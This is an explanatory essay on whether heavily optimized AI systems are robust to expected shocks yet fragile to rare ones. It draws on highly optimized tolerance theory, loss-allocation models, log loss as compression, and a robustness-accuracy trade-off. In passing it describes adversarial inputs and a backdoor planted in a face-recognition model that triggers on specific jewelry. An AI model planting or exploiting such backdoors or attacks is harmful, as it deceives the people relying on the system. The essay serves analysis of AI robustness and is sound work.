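# Are heavily optimized AI systems robust to expected shocks but fragile to rare ones?

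## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Highly optimized tolerance (HOT) is a theory from physics and control engineering about systems that design or natural selection has tuned for high performance. Carlson and Doyle, who had power grids, computer networks and living organisms in mind, argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that such tuning makes a system robust to the disturbances its designers planned for but very sensitive to unplanned disturbances and design flaws. The usual phrase for this is "robust yet fragile". Doyle writes in *Network Complexity and Robustness* that such systems "work really well most of the time" but occasionally fail, and that these failures can be catastrophic.

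Neural networks, the programs behind nearly all current AI, are also heavily optimized. Does training likewise make them robust to whatever was common in training and fragile to whatever was rare?

The answer matters to anyone who relies on test scores. In an invented example, one input in 10,000 is of a rare kind, and a system gets 1% of ordinary inputs and 10% of rare ones wrong. After further training, it gets 0.5% of ordinary inputs and 50% of rare ones wrong. Its overall error rate roughly halves. A random test of 10,000 inputs contains about one rare case, so it shows the improvement but almost none of the deterioration. If a mistake on a rare input does a thousand times as much harm as one on an ordinary input, the average harm per input almost triples.

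The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The causes it lists include outdated tests, tests that cover a narrow set of tasks, and test questions that have leaked into the training data. If HOT applies to neural networks, optimization itself would be a further cause, because it would move failures out of the common cases, where most testing happens, and into the rare ones. New test questions of the same sort would not remove this cause.

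### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. It consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between two units has a numerical strength called a weight. The first layer receives the input as numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph. Each later layer transforms the output of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the answer, often as a probability for each possible label.

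An algorithm sets the weights during training. Developers usually start from random values and feed in examples for which they know the right answer. A formula called the loss turns each output into a penalty. For classifiers and language models the usual choice is log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 about 4.6. The algorithm then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the penalty, and adjusts the weight a small step in that direction. The process repeats over millions or billions of examples.

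The quantity that training pushes down is an average:

L(w) = (1/n) × [ℓ(x₁, y₁; w) + ℓ(x₂, y₂; w) + … + ℓ(xₙ, yₙ; w)]

Here w is the full set of weights, n is the number of examples, and ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; w) is the penalty on example i, which has input xᵢ and correct answer yᵢ. A kind of situation that makes up one in 10,000 examples contributes one in 10,000 of the terms. The formula doesn't account for the real-world harm a mistake would cause unless developers add a term for it.

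A system's design distribution is the mix of situations its developers optimize it for, including how often each one occurs. For a neural network, this means its training data and tasks. An expected shock is a disturbance that is common in that mix, and a rare shock is one that is infrequent or missing from it. Rarity in this sense is relative to the training and may have little to do with where people use the system. For example, snow would be a rare shock to a driving system trained on data from Arizona, even if people use it in Norway.

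Developers normally hold back some examples from training and measure the network's errors on those. This catches a network that has only memorized its training examples. But the held-out examples usually come from the same mix as the training examples, with the same small share of unusual cases. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for caution, which is that two networks can perform equally well on the training set while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and can then behave differently on new inputs.

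A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of a text, a stage called pre-training. The right answer is whatever came next in the original, so nobody has to label the examples, which can number in the trillions. Supervised fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen collection, such as good answers to users' questions or a large set of radiological images. This changes the mix of examples the model is optimized for.

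Reinforcement learning works without a fixed right answer. The model produces an output, the output receives a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-reward outputs more probable. The reward may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. The algorithm again raises an average, here the average reward over the training tasks. Because the model trains on its own outputs, part of the design distribution shifts during training.

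Optimization pressure is how far a system has been pushed toward its objective. It increases with more training, more capacity (more weights), tighter resource limits, and stronger selection among candidate systems.

### Four kinds of rare shock

Discussions of rare events and AI often run together four things that call for different evidence and different remedies.

One kind of rare event is the infrequent case, which comes from the same distribution as common cases but seldom occurs. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should stop at a stop sign but ignore one on somebody's shirt, on the side of a bus, or held upside down by a traffic officer. A large enough collection of driving data will contain a few such scenes, and collecting more data will slowly add others.

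Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. An everyday case from Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, is a program that looks for tumours: developers train it on patients from a few hospitals, and then other hospitals start to use it. Koh and colleagues describe the training data as a mixture of domains, here hospitals:

P(train) = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + q_D P_D

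Each P is the distribution of data from one hospital, and each q is that hospital's share of the training set. In use, the shares are different. A hospital that supplied no training data may now supply every image, or a group that made up 2% of patients in the training set may make up half the patients at some clinic. So, unlike the shirt with the stop sign, this kind of shock can be rare in the design distribution but happen constantly in practice. The line between this case and the infrequent case is not sharp because, as Koh and colleagues point out, a domain may be present in the training data at a very low frequency.

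People choose other inputs deliberately to cause a mistake. A spammer, for example, rewords an advertisement until it gets past the filter. Such inputs are called adversarial examples, a term that often refers to ordinary inputs with a slight, deliberate change. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use the term more broadly, for any input that an attacker designs to make a model err. In their view, such an input need not differ from one that arises by accident. A self-driving car's camera records much the same picture whether wind or a vandal knocked over a stop sign.

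An adversary makes a rare input common, so its frequency in the training data doesn't indicate how often it will turn up. A slide from Columbia University's *Security is Hard* makes the same point: "Your adversary is creating improbabilities." The dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* includes a calculation for a system that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make the system misbehave, a random input has only one chance in 10^2300 of being among them. At a billion random inputs per second, the system would not misbehave before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the system may still find one such input and can then send it repeatedly.

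Random testing therefore gives little protection against an attacker. MIT's *What is Security?* (2023), a set of course notes, uses a car stereo as an example. A manufacturer can switch it on and off 10,000 times and play music through it without ever coming across the malicious data from a USB device that would let somebody hijack the car. The danger doesn't depend on malice, since a search program without any intentions could find the same inputs. The security expert in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* remarks that the optimization matters, meaning the systematic selection of odd inputs.

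The remaining kind is a flaw or damage inside the system. The input may be ordinary, but the system is no longer, or never was, what its designers intended. For example, a faulty memory chip might change one stored weight. Developers also now commonly build on a model that somebody else has trained and inherit whatever surprises it contains, according to a piece from the University of Edinburgh. HOT covers internal flaws as well as outside disturbances, so the question includes these flaws even when the input is ordinary.

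The kinds can also combine. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a backdoor, a hidden fault that an attacker plants in a model during training. In their example, a face-recognition gate works normally until the attacker walks up wearing a particular piece of jewelry.

### The prediction and the three claims

HOT predicts that a system designers have optimized for average performance under known risks will withstand those risks better than a less optimized one, but be more sensitive to unplanned disturbances and to defects in its own parts. *Complexity and robustness* (2002), a later paper on the theory, presents the fragility as inevitably intertwined with the robustness, rather than as an accident of a particular design.

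Applied to AI, this breaks up into three claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

The profile claim is that AI systems do well on expected shocks and badly on rare ones. Researchers can test it by sorting test cases by how common they are in the training data and comparing error rates. A much higher error rate on the rare cases would support the claim, and similar rates would count against it. Some rare cases, such as a stop sign behind a branch, are difficult for people too, so human error rates on the same cases are a useful comparison.

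The stronger, causal claim is that more optimization makes performance on rare shocks worse than it would have been with less. Measuring a single system cannot establish this, because the system may do badly on rare shocks only because it has not learned to handle them, even if optimization did no harm. Carlson and Doyle make the necessary comparison in a model of forest fires, where they test optimized layouts against random ones. For neural networks, the equivalent is to give the same rare shocks to a lightly and a heavily optimized version of a system. The error rates below are invented to illustrate two possible results of such an experiment.

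| System | Errors on expected shocks | Errors on rare shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Lightly optimized | 10% | 60% |
| Heavily optimized, outcome A | 2% | 40% |
| Heavily optimized, outcome B | 2% | 75% |

Both outcomes fit the profile claim, but only outcome B supports the causal claim, which requires errors on rare shocks to rise in absolute terms. Outcome A is easy to misread as growing fragility because the rare error rate goes from 6 times the common rate to 20 times, even though the heavily optimized system does better on both common and rare shocks.

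The two versions should also differ in as little else as possible. Copies of one network saved at several points during its training make a cleaner comparison than products from two companies, which differ in data, size and much else. Several points are better than two because errors on rare shocks might fall at first and rise later.

The tail claim is that the sizes of failures, as distinct from their frequency, follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which enormous failures are much more likely than under a bell curve or an exponential distribution. The standard example is a power law, in which the probability of a failure of size x or larger is proportional to x^(−α) for some positive constant α. If α is 1, a failure ten times as large is only ten times as rare. The worst event on record can then be thousands of times as bad as the typical one.

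Testing this claim requires data on many failures and a measure of their size, such as money lost or people hurt. Sizes that span several orders of magnitude, with frequency falling more slowly than exponentially as size increases, would support the claim. Sizes that cluster around a typical value, or whose frequency falls exponentially, would count against it. A test that only marks answers right or wrong cannot settle the question.

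Data can also look like a power law without following one. Doyle generated random numbers from an exponential distribution, plotted their frequencies on logarithmic axes, and got what looked like a power law with a slope of 1.5. Even a real power law would be weak evidence for HOT, since Doyle warns against reading one as the signature of any specific mechanism. HOT also doesn't require an exact power law. According to the review *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), the tail may take another heavy-tailed form, depending on the objective and the constraints. Carlson and Doyle call power laws the "least consequential" of the features they list.

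## Highly optimized tolerance: the theory and its risk-averse variant

The theory of highly optimized tolerance starts from a toy model of a forest, which Carlson and Doyle describe as "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". The model is simple enough to show where the robustness comes from and what trade-offs it involves.

### The forest model

The forest is a square grid of 32 by 32 sites, each of which holds a tree or stands empty. A single spark lands on the grid. On an empty site it does nothing. On a tree it starts a fire, which spreads between directly adjacent trees until it has burned the whole connected cluster. The yield Y is the share of the grid that still has trees afterwards, averaged over the places where the spark might land:

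Y = ρ − ⟨f⟩

Here ρ is the share of sites with trees before the fire, and ⟨f⟩ is the average share that burns.

Adding trees raises ρ but also joins clusters together. If a forester plants at random on a large grid, the yield rises until about 59% of the sites have trees. Around this critical density, a single cluster spans the grid and the yield starts to fall. In an infinitely large forest above the critical density, the yield is ρ − P², where P is the share of the grid in the spanning cluster, because the spark hits that cluster with probability P and then burns a share P of the grid.

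A designer who knows where sparks tend to land can do much better. In Carlson and Doyle's example, the spark probability falls off from the upper left corner like the tail of a Gaussian (a bell curve), so steeply that a spark is more than 10^20 times as likely to hit that corner as the opposite one. They begin with an empty grid and add one tree at a time, always at the site that gives the highest expected yield. This search covers only a tiny fraction of the possible layouts but reaches yields above 0.9.

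In the resulting layout, unbroken lines of empty sites act as firebreaks between compact patches of trees. Firebreaks are denser and patches are smaller where sparks are more likely. A different method, which fills the grid with trees and then searches for the best set of straight cuts across it, produces the same pattern. In the published version of the work, Carlson and Doyle report that even a small amount of design puts the forest in a HOT state.

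This pattern produces the heavy tail because most sparks land among small patches and burn little, while an occasional spark in the quiet region burns a very large patch. Fire sizes therefore have a power-law tail even though the spark probabilities fall off much faster than a power law. Of the forests that Carlson and Doyle compare, the random one has the largest average fire despite having the fewest trees, so the heavy tail doesn't show that optimization made large fires more common. As long as sparks land where the designer expected, the optimized forest has a higher yield and a smaller average fire than the random one.

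Carlson and Doyle list four features of a HOT system:

1. high yield that is robust to the uncertainties in the design
2. extreme sensitivity to design flaws and unforeseen disturbances
3. a specialized, structured layout
4. power laws in the sizes of events

The optimized forest is sensitive to flaws in its layout and to changes in where sparks land. If one tree stands by mistake in a firebreak, fire can spread through it into the next patch. When Carlson and Doyle take a layout optimized for a Gaussian distribution of sparks and let sparks hit every site with equal probability, the frequency of fires increases in proportion to their size, so large fires become more common than small ones. A patch's chance of catching fire now depends only on its area, and the largest patches are those the designer left unprotected because sparks rarely landed there. In a random forest, neither small changes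 to the layout nor the location of the sparks affects the distribution of fire sizes.

So the same forest is robust in one respect and fragile in others. *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) defines robustness for a particular property of a particular system under a particular set of disturbances. Fragility is the lack of robustness, so it must be specified in the same way. Here the property is the yield and the system is the layout. The yield is robust to a spark from the expected distribution, but fragile to a different spark distribution or a misplaced tree.

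Carlson and Doyle also suggest recognizing HOT systems in practice by replacing their special, designed parts with more random ones and seeing whether the behavior changes radically. In their laboratory example, water flowing through a straight, smooth pipe can stay orderly up to a Reynolds number (a measure that rises with the speed of the flow) of 100,000, while in rough or twisting pipes it turns turbulent below 1,000. The smooth pipe carries much more water at the same pressure, but slight roughness or vibration can remove this advantage. The example shows only a drop from the pipe's own best performance, which is not enough to support the causal claim.

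A designer can gain some protection by accepting less than the maximum yield. Carlson and Doyle show such a layout, with somewhat fewer trees and a checkerboard of single trees in the spark-prone corner. They write that a designer can also give up some yield to plan for flaws in the firebreaks or for several sparks at once.

All of this depends on protection being scarce. Manning, Carlson and Doyle point out a flaw in the forest model in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*. Firebreaks one site wide take up very little of the land on a very large grid. If a 10,000 by 10,000 grid has a firebreak every 100 sites in both directions, the firebreaks take up about 2% of the land, and no fire can burn more than about 0.01% of the forest, wherever the spark lands. As the grid grows, the yield can approach 100% for any distribution of sparks, and the fragility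 to changes in that distribution disappears. Real firebreaks cost money to cut and maintain, and later versions of the theory include the cost explicitly.

### The probability-loss-resource model

Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, dropped the grid and kept a list of possible events. Event i has probability p_i and causes a loss l_i, which depends on the resources r_i that the designer has assigned to it. The designer's problem in this probability-loss-resource (PLR) model is to

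minimize J = Σ p_i l_i, with l_i = f(r_i) and Σ r_i ≤ R

J is the expected loss and R is the total budget. The events are independent of each other and compete only for resources. Doyle and Carlson use this family of loss functions:

f(r) = (c/β) × (r^(−β) − 1) if β > 0

f(r) = −c × log r if β = 0

Each r lies between 0 and 1, and full protection (r = 1) brings the loss to zero. The constant c sets the units, and β describes how steeply losses grow as protection decreases. In a forest, halving the density of firebreaks makes each patch twice as long and twice as wide, so the burned area is four times as large and β = 2. For a long document cut into linked web files, halving the number of cuts makes each file twice as long, so β = 1.

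To find the best allocation, consider a small addition to r_i. It reduces the expected loss by c × p_i × r_i^(−(1+β)) per unit of resource. If this figure were higher for one event than for another, the designer could gain by moving resources between them, so at the optimum it must be equal for all events. That gives

r_i = R × p_i^(1/(1+β)) / Σ_j p_j^(1/(1+β))

More likely events get more resources, but the resources grow more slowly than the probability. When β = 1, an event that is 100 times as likely as another gets 10 times the resources.

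Putting this allocation back into f shows how rare events become large ones. For β above 0, the loss from a rare event grows roughly as p_i^(−β/(1+β)), and turning the relation round gives

p_i ∝ (1 + β l_i / c)^(−(1 + 1/β))

which is a power law for large losses. If the data cover the range of sizes densely enough, the probability of a loss of at least l falls as l^(−1/β). With β = 0 the loss grows only with the logarithm of 1/p_i, so probability falls exponentially with loss and there is no heavy tail. This special case is Claude Shannon's theory of data compression, in which common symbols get short codes, and it contains the same logarithm as log loss.

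An invented example with β = 1, c = 1 and R = 1 shows the trade-off. The loss from an event is then 1/r − 1. One design is optimal for the stated probabilities, and the other splits the budget equally among the three events.

| Event | Probability | Resources, tuned design | Loss, tuned design | Loss, equal design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.22 | 3.50 | 2.0 |
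| C | 0.01 | 0.07 | 12.49 | 2.0 |

The tuned design has an expected loss of 0.82, compared with 2.0 for the equal design. It achieves this by giving event C only 7% of the budget, so C does six times as much damage when it happens as it would under the equal design. In this model, optimization makes the rare event worse in absolute terms, as the causal claim requires.

If the probabilities change to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the tuned design's expected loss rises to 3.0. The equal design still loses 2.0 because its loss is the same whatever happens. Slightly more of the tuned design's increase comes from B than from C. B was never extremely rare, but it is now five times as common, and the tuned design gave it little protection. A design optimized for the new probabilities would have an expected loss of 1.75.

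A modest misjudgment of the risks would reduce the tuned design's advantage here without reversing it. If the probabilities move gradually from the old set to the new one, the tuned design remains better than the equal design until they are about 54% of the way there. Doyle and Carlson warn mainly about the rarest events, which receive the fewest resources. An error in the probabilities of these events can cause losses as large as those from the largest event.

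The harm to event C also depends on the fixed budget, because any extra protection for A and B has to be taken from C. If R rises from 1 to 2.33, the optimal design protects A and B completely and has a third of a unit left for C. The losses from A and B are then zero, and the loss from C is 2.0, no worse than under the equal design with the original budget. More resources can therefore improve common and rare cases together, even when the designer cares only about the average.

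Doyle and Carlson compared the model with data on 4,284 fires on US Fish and Wildlife Service lands from 1986 to 1995, and on 130,000 web file transfers at Boston University in 1994 and 1995. With β set to 2 for the fires and 1 for the web, the predicted distributions fit the data closely. The fit is only modest support for optimization as the cause because, as they acknowledge, nobody had optimized either the forests or the early web as a whole. They also note that fires from periods without human intervention seem to have similar exponents, and suggest that natural barriers may stop an advancing fire much as man-made ones do.

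### Risk-averse design

Minimizing the average loss treats one fire that burns 1,000 trees as being as bad as 1,000 fires that burn one tree each. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) argues that the heavy tail depends on this assumption, which economists call risk neutrality. A risk-neutral forester will accept an occasional disaster for slightly more timber on average, so disasters happen even if every firebreak is perfect and the sparks land as expected. The paper compares this to gambling, where a player who maximizes total return is certain to be ruined eventually.

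Their alternative is "constrained optimization with limited deviations", or COLD. The designer maximizes the average of a utility instead of the average yield:

u(s) = (1 − s)^a / a

Here s is the share of the forest that burns, and a sets the attitude to risk. When a = 1, the objective is the average yield again and the result is HOT. When a is below 1, each further loss counts for more than the one before it. When a is below 0, the loss of the entire forest is infinitely bad.

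This cuts off the tail of the fire-size distribution. Small fires still follow the HOT power law, but large fires become much rarer, and when a is negative the probability of losing everything goes to zero. At a = −5 the power law holds for only about 20% of the range of fire sizes.

Risk aversion lowers the mean yield only slightly in the forest model. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites with Gaussian sparks, Newman and colleagues found a mean yield of 0.904 for the HOT design, 0.900 for a = −3 and 0.888 for a = −5. The drop from 0.904 to 0.888 looks somewhat bigger when measured as a shortfall from a full forest, which grows by about a sixth, from 9.6% to 11.2%. They add that risk aversion could reduce average performance more in other models, including PLR.

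These results concern disasters caused by the expected sparks. Newman and colleagues only conjectured that the risk-averse forest also copes better with misplaced trees and unexpected sparks. They reasoned that its largest patches are smaller, so a gap in a firebreak joins two smaller patches and a spark in the wrong place burns less.

The three-event example above agrees with the conjecture. A simple way to make its designer risk-averse is to have them minimize the average squared loss. The best allocation is then 0.55 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.15 for C.

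| Design | Largest loss | Expected loss, original probabilities | Expected loss, changed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the average | 12.5 | 0.82 | 3.0 |
| Risk-averse | 5.6 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| Equal shares | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Under the original probabilities, the risk-averse design's expected loss is about a fifth higher than the tuned design's. After the change, it does about as well as equal shares and much better than the tuned design. One example doesn't prove a general result, and a change that made A even more common would favor the tuned design. But the example shows that fragility to a change in the risks can depend heavily on the objective, and that a designer can remove much of it without knowing what the change will be.

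The kind of design that results depends on what did the optimizing. Newman and colleagues suppose that people are generally risk-averse and will prefer COLD designs, while blind evolution might maximize yield. Over long periods, though, evolution might also favor COLD, because lineages have to survive rare events. Developers can also train neural networks on risk-averse objectives.

### The dispute over exponents

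A power-law tail is more worrying when its exponent α is smaller. A fire ten times as large is about 3 times as rare if α is 1/2, and about 32 times as rare if α is 3/2.

Different versions of HOT predict different values of the exponent α. Newman and colleagues solved a version of the forest model in which patch size varies smoothly from place to place, and found α = 1 + 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. This gives 3/2 for a two-dimensional forest, and their simulations agreed. They noted that Carlson and Doyle's simulations had given roughly 1, perhaps because of too few data points, and that real forest fires have an exponent of about 1/2. The PLR model gives α = 1/d, which is 1/2 for a two-dimensional forest and matches the real fires.

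Manning and colleagues traced the disagreement to how densely the designer can place barriers. They studied a one-dimensional forest, a line divided by a limited number of cuts, in which sparks become exponentially less likely along the line. Where sparks are frequent, the cuts are close together and neighboring segments have nearly the same length, so the assumption of smooth variation holds and α is 2, as the smooth model predicts for one dimension. Where sparks are rare, the cuts are far apart and each segment is much longer than the last. The assumption then fails, and α falls to 1, the PLR value.

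So a single system can have both exponents, the steeper one for small events and the shallower one for large ones. Records of disasters mostly cover large events, because few people keep track of tiny fires or brief power cuts. That would explain why the PLR exponent has matched the data and why Manning and colleagues knew of no clear case of the steeper one.

Manning and colleagues discuss a weakness in the explanation. In a single optimized system with exponential sparks, the largest events are so few and so far apart in size that hardly any points lie on the shallow part of the curve. To fill it in, they combine many simulated systems that differ slightly in size. They suggest that real data sets are similar mixtures, with fires from many forests or traffic from many websites. This is plausible, but the match to data then depends on an assumption about how the data were combined, as well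 as on optimization.

HOT allows several power-law exponents, so matching one of them gives it little support. A better test is how the exponent changes with dimension. HOT predicts steeper power laws in systems with fewer dimensions, while competing models of critical systems predict the opposite. Doyle and Carlson found that brush fires in California, where rugged terrain breaks the land into something closer to one-dimensional strips, have a steeper distribution than forest fires elsewhere and fit β = 1. This favors HOT over its competitors as an account of fires, but it doesn't show how any particular system would behave under unforeseen conditions.

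### Bode's integral

In the models so far, a designer chooses to trade protection against rare events for better average performance. Control engineers work with a trade-off that they cannot decline. It applies to feedback systems, which measure their own output and correct it, as a cruise control does with a car's speed. Let S(ω) be the size of the system's response to a disturbance of frequency ω, divided by the size of the disturbance itself. Where S is below 1, the system dampens the disturbance, and where S is above 1, it amplifies it. Bode's integral states that

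∫₀^∞ log S(ω) dω = 0

The logarithm is negative where the system dampens disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. Any improvement at some frequencies therefore requires an equal deterioration at others. Csete and Doyle (2002) call this a "conservation of fragility" law in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity*.

They illustrate it with a small feedback loop in which the designer can increase the gain, the strength of the correction. Their equations imply that at a gain of 0.1, a slow disturbance with a frequency of 0.01 gets through at 75% of its size, and the loop never amplifies a disturbance by more than about 7%. At a gain of 10, only 1% of the slow disturbance gets through, but the loop more than triples a faster one with a frequency of about 0.3. The higher gain makes the loop react more quickly and also makes it oscillate.

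For the equality to hold, the system must be linear, meaning that its responses to separate disturbances add up, and the loop must be stable. With the feedback disconnected, the components must have no exponentially growing instability, and their combined response must fall off fast enough at high frequencies (in the standard case, at least as fast as 1/ω²). If the components have such an instability, the integral is positive and the system must amplify more than it dampens. Csete and Doyle mention this case in a note, saying that in relatively rare circumstances the equation becomes an inequality, which is worse for the designer.

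Bode's integral concerns frequencies of oscillation, not how often disturbances occur, so its connection to HOT comes through design. Since some amplification is unavoidable, Csete and Doyle recommend placing it where it is tolerable and where uncertainties are relatively small. A sensible engineer will therefore dampen common disturbances and leave the amplification at frequencies that seldom occur, which makes the system robust yet fragile. The PLR designer does much the same with a limited budget. In the PLR model, however, a larger budget helps everywhere, whereas no budget can make Bode's integral negative under the stated conditions.

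Later work has found related limits in other linear systems. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives analytical and numerical evidence that a large network with linear dynamics cannot be both robust to changes in its connection strengths and efficient at tasks such as responding to outside signals or carrying information over long distances.

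Feedback also creates a risk unrelated to frequencies, because the control system itself can fail. Csete and Doyle give the example of a Lego robot that avoids obstacles. Without its control system, it is an ordinary toy on wheels, but a small software bug in a working control system could make it steer toward obstacles. The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which Alderson and Doyle cite, failed in this way. Shortly after launch, a software error crashed the backup flight computer and, moments later, the main one. The faulty code was left over from Ariane 4 and had no function in that phase of the flight.

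### An immune system that adapts too far

The forester optimizes once, for known probabilities, but many systems adapt step by step to past events. *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* (Stromberg and Carlson, 2006) models one such system, the aging immune system.

A young immune system consists mostly of naive cells, whose receptors vary at random, so together they recognize almost any germ moderately well. An infection leaves memory cells that recognize the same germ and make its next attack much milder. Stromberg and Carlson measure the loss from an infection by how many germs are present and for how long, and in their example it falls from 8,860 at the first exposure to 1,525 at the second. But the body keeps the total number of cells constant, at 33,000 in the main simulation. Because memory cells outlast naive ones, each new memory cell takes the place of a naive cell. The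 constant total works like the budget R in the PLR model.

The simulation includes 36 possible infections, a few common and many rare, with fixed probabilities. It draws 400 infections at random, and after each one Stromberg and Carlson calculate the expected loss from the next, weighted by the true probabilities. The expected loss falls at first, reaches its minimum after about 250 infections, and then rises. The spread of possible losses grows throughout, most sharply near the end, when hardly any naive cells remain. Across 600 runs, the distribution of losses is narrow at the start, broader at the minimum, and extremely heavy-tailed after 400 infections.

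The forest model has no counterpart to the rise in average loss after 250 infections. An optimized forest does worse on average only if something differs from the plan, such as where the sparks land. Here the average loss rises while the probabilities stay the same, because nothing in the model stops the adaptation at the best point. Every infection adds memory cells, whether or not they reduce the average loss more than the naive cells they replace. Until the average loss reaches its minimum, the system gives up protection against rare germs in exchange for a lower average loss, as HOT describes. After that it is overspecialized and keeps giving up protection without lowering the average loss.

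The simulation bears directly on the causal claim because it follows one system from little adaptation to a great deal. But the model is strongly simplified. It leaves out helper T cells and the mutation by which real immune cells improve their fit to a germ, and it describes germs by only two characteristics. Stromberg and Carlson also state that the fragility appears only if some diseases are so rare that a first encounter is likely only after the naive cells have run out.

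*Optimal evolutionary decision-making to store immune memory* presents a related model that varies lifespan instead. In the model, an immune strategy that is optimal for few infections becomes highly inefficient when the organism lives longer than expected and gets many more infections.

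## Does the theory carry over to trained neural networks?

Data compression provides the closest formal link between HOT and neural networks. When β = 0, the PLR model becomes Shannon's problem of encoding messages in as few digits as possible. Doyle and Carlson identify short code words as the scarce resource. No code word may be the beginning of another, or a reader could not tell where one ends. If one symbol gets the binary code word 0, no other code word can start with 0, which rules out half of all possible code words. A code word of l digits uses up a share r = 2^(−l) of the possible code words, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. At the optimum, each symbol's share equals its probability p, so its code word has −log₂ p digits, ignoring rounding.

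### Log loss as a resource problem

Log loss has the same form. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) connects log loss to compression through arithmetic coding, a method that uses a model's predictions to compress a file. Each possible text gets an interval between 0 and 1, as wide as the probability the model gives to that text. Narrower intervals take more digits to specify, and the number of digits almost exactly equals the model's total log loss. Minimizing a language model's log loss therefore minimizes the length of the compressed text, as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) also states.

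If log loss is compression and compression is the β = 0 case of the PLR model, then training on log loss is also a PLR problem. This conclusion is an inference from the two results. The fixed budget is the total probability of 1 that a language model must divide among all possible next pieces of text, so giving more to one leaves less for the others.

The three events from the earlier example illustrate this budget. The tuned model assigns each event its true probability, and the other model assigns each a probability of one third. Losses are calculated with natural logarithms.

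| Event | Probability | Loss, tuned model | Loss, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.09 | 2.41 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.10 |

The tuned model's expected loss is 0.36, about a third of what equal shares would give, but its loss on C is four times what equal shares would give. If the probabilities change to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the tuned model's expected loss rises to 1.59, which is worse than with equal shares. So the robust-yet-fragile pattern also appears with log loss, but it is milder than with β = 1, where the loss on C was six times that of equal shares.

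Misestimating a rare event's frequency raises the loss further. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (2025) explains that the expected loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. If an event happens 1% of the time but a model gives it a probability of one in 10,000, the loss each time it happens is 9.2 instead of 4.6, and the expected loss over all cases is about 65% above the minimum. The opposite mistake, giving 1% to an event that happens once in 10,000 cases, adds only about a quarter as much to the expected loss. If a model gives zero probability to something that does happen, the loss is infinite. Training with log loss therefore heavily penalizes ruling out anything in the training data, but it doesn't penalize ruling out events that are missing from the data.

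A model can work correctly and still have a high loss on a rare event. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested language models on sentences with common and rare words. In every base model, the average log probability per word fell steadily as the words became rarer, and the total drop averaged 2.58. Much of this drop is what a good model should produce, since rare words are less likely. The models would be defective only if they gave rare words less probability than the context justified, or handled the sentences wrongly in other ways.

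The link also weakens the tail claim, because β = 0 is the only case of the PLR model without a power-law tail. Log loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2 only when the event's probability falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000. Real harm could still have a heavy tail, since log loss measures how low a probability the model assigned to an outcome, not how much damage a mistake does. But the heavy tail would have to come from something else, such as how accidents spread.

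### Ten thousand weak clues

Log loss explains why rare events produce larger losses, but not why a network that recognizes a photograph can fail on a copy with changes too small for a person to see. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task in which optimizing for average accuracy produces this failure.

Each input in the task belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1, and consists of a list of numbers called features. The first feature equals y 95% of the time. Each of the others, the weak features, is drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean slightly on the correct side of zero. With 10,000 weak features, a mean of 0.03y is enough for the argument, even though a single feature with that mean has the right sign only 51.2% of the time.

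Their sum is much more informative. When y = +1, the 10,000 means add up to 300, while the random variation partly cancels out, leaving a standard deviation of only 100. A classifier that uses the sign of the sum errs only when the sum falls more than three standard deviations below its mean. The table shows the effect of changing each weak feature by 0.06, which is small compared with its standard deviation of 1.

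| Change to the weak features | Mean of the sum if y = +1 | Standard deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 100 | 99.87% |
| 0.06 each, in random directions | 300 | 100.2 | 99.86% |
| 0.06 each, all toward the wrong class | −300 | 100 | 0.13% |

The random changes mostly cancel, so together they typically move the sum by about 6. A random test would never move it by 300, which is 50 times as far, but an attacker can do so by making every change push the sum in the same direction.

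A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time and keeps that accuracy under the same attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can combine near-perfect accuracy on unaltered data with high accuracy under attack. In the unaltered data, the first feature contradicts the weak ones in about 5% of cases. A classifier with 99% accuracy must get at least four fifths of these cases right, which means following the weak features. The attack makes the weak features point to the wrong answer. In the 95% of cases where the first feature is right, this creates the same conflict, and the classifier again follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time. It is therefore correct in at most a fifth of these cases, which limits its accuracy under attack to 19%. For a classifier with 96% accuracy on unaltered data,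 the limit is 76%.

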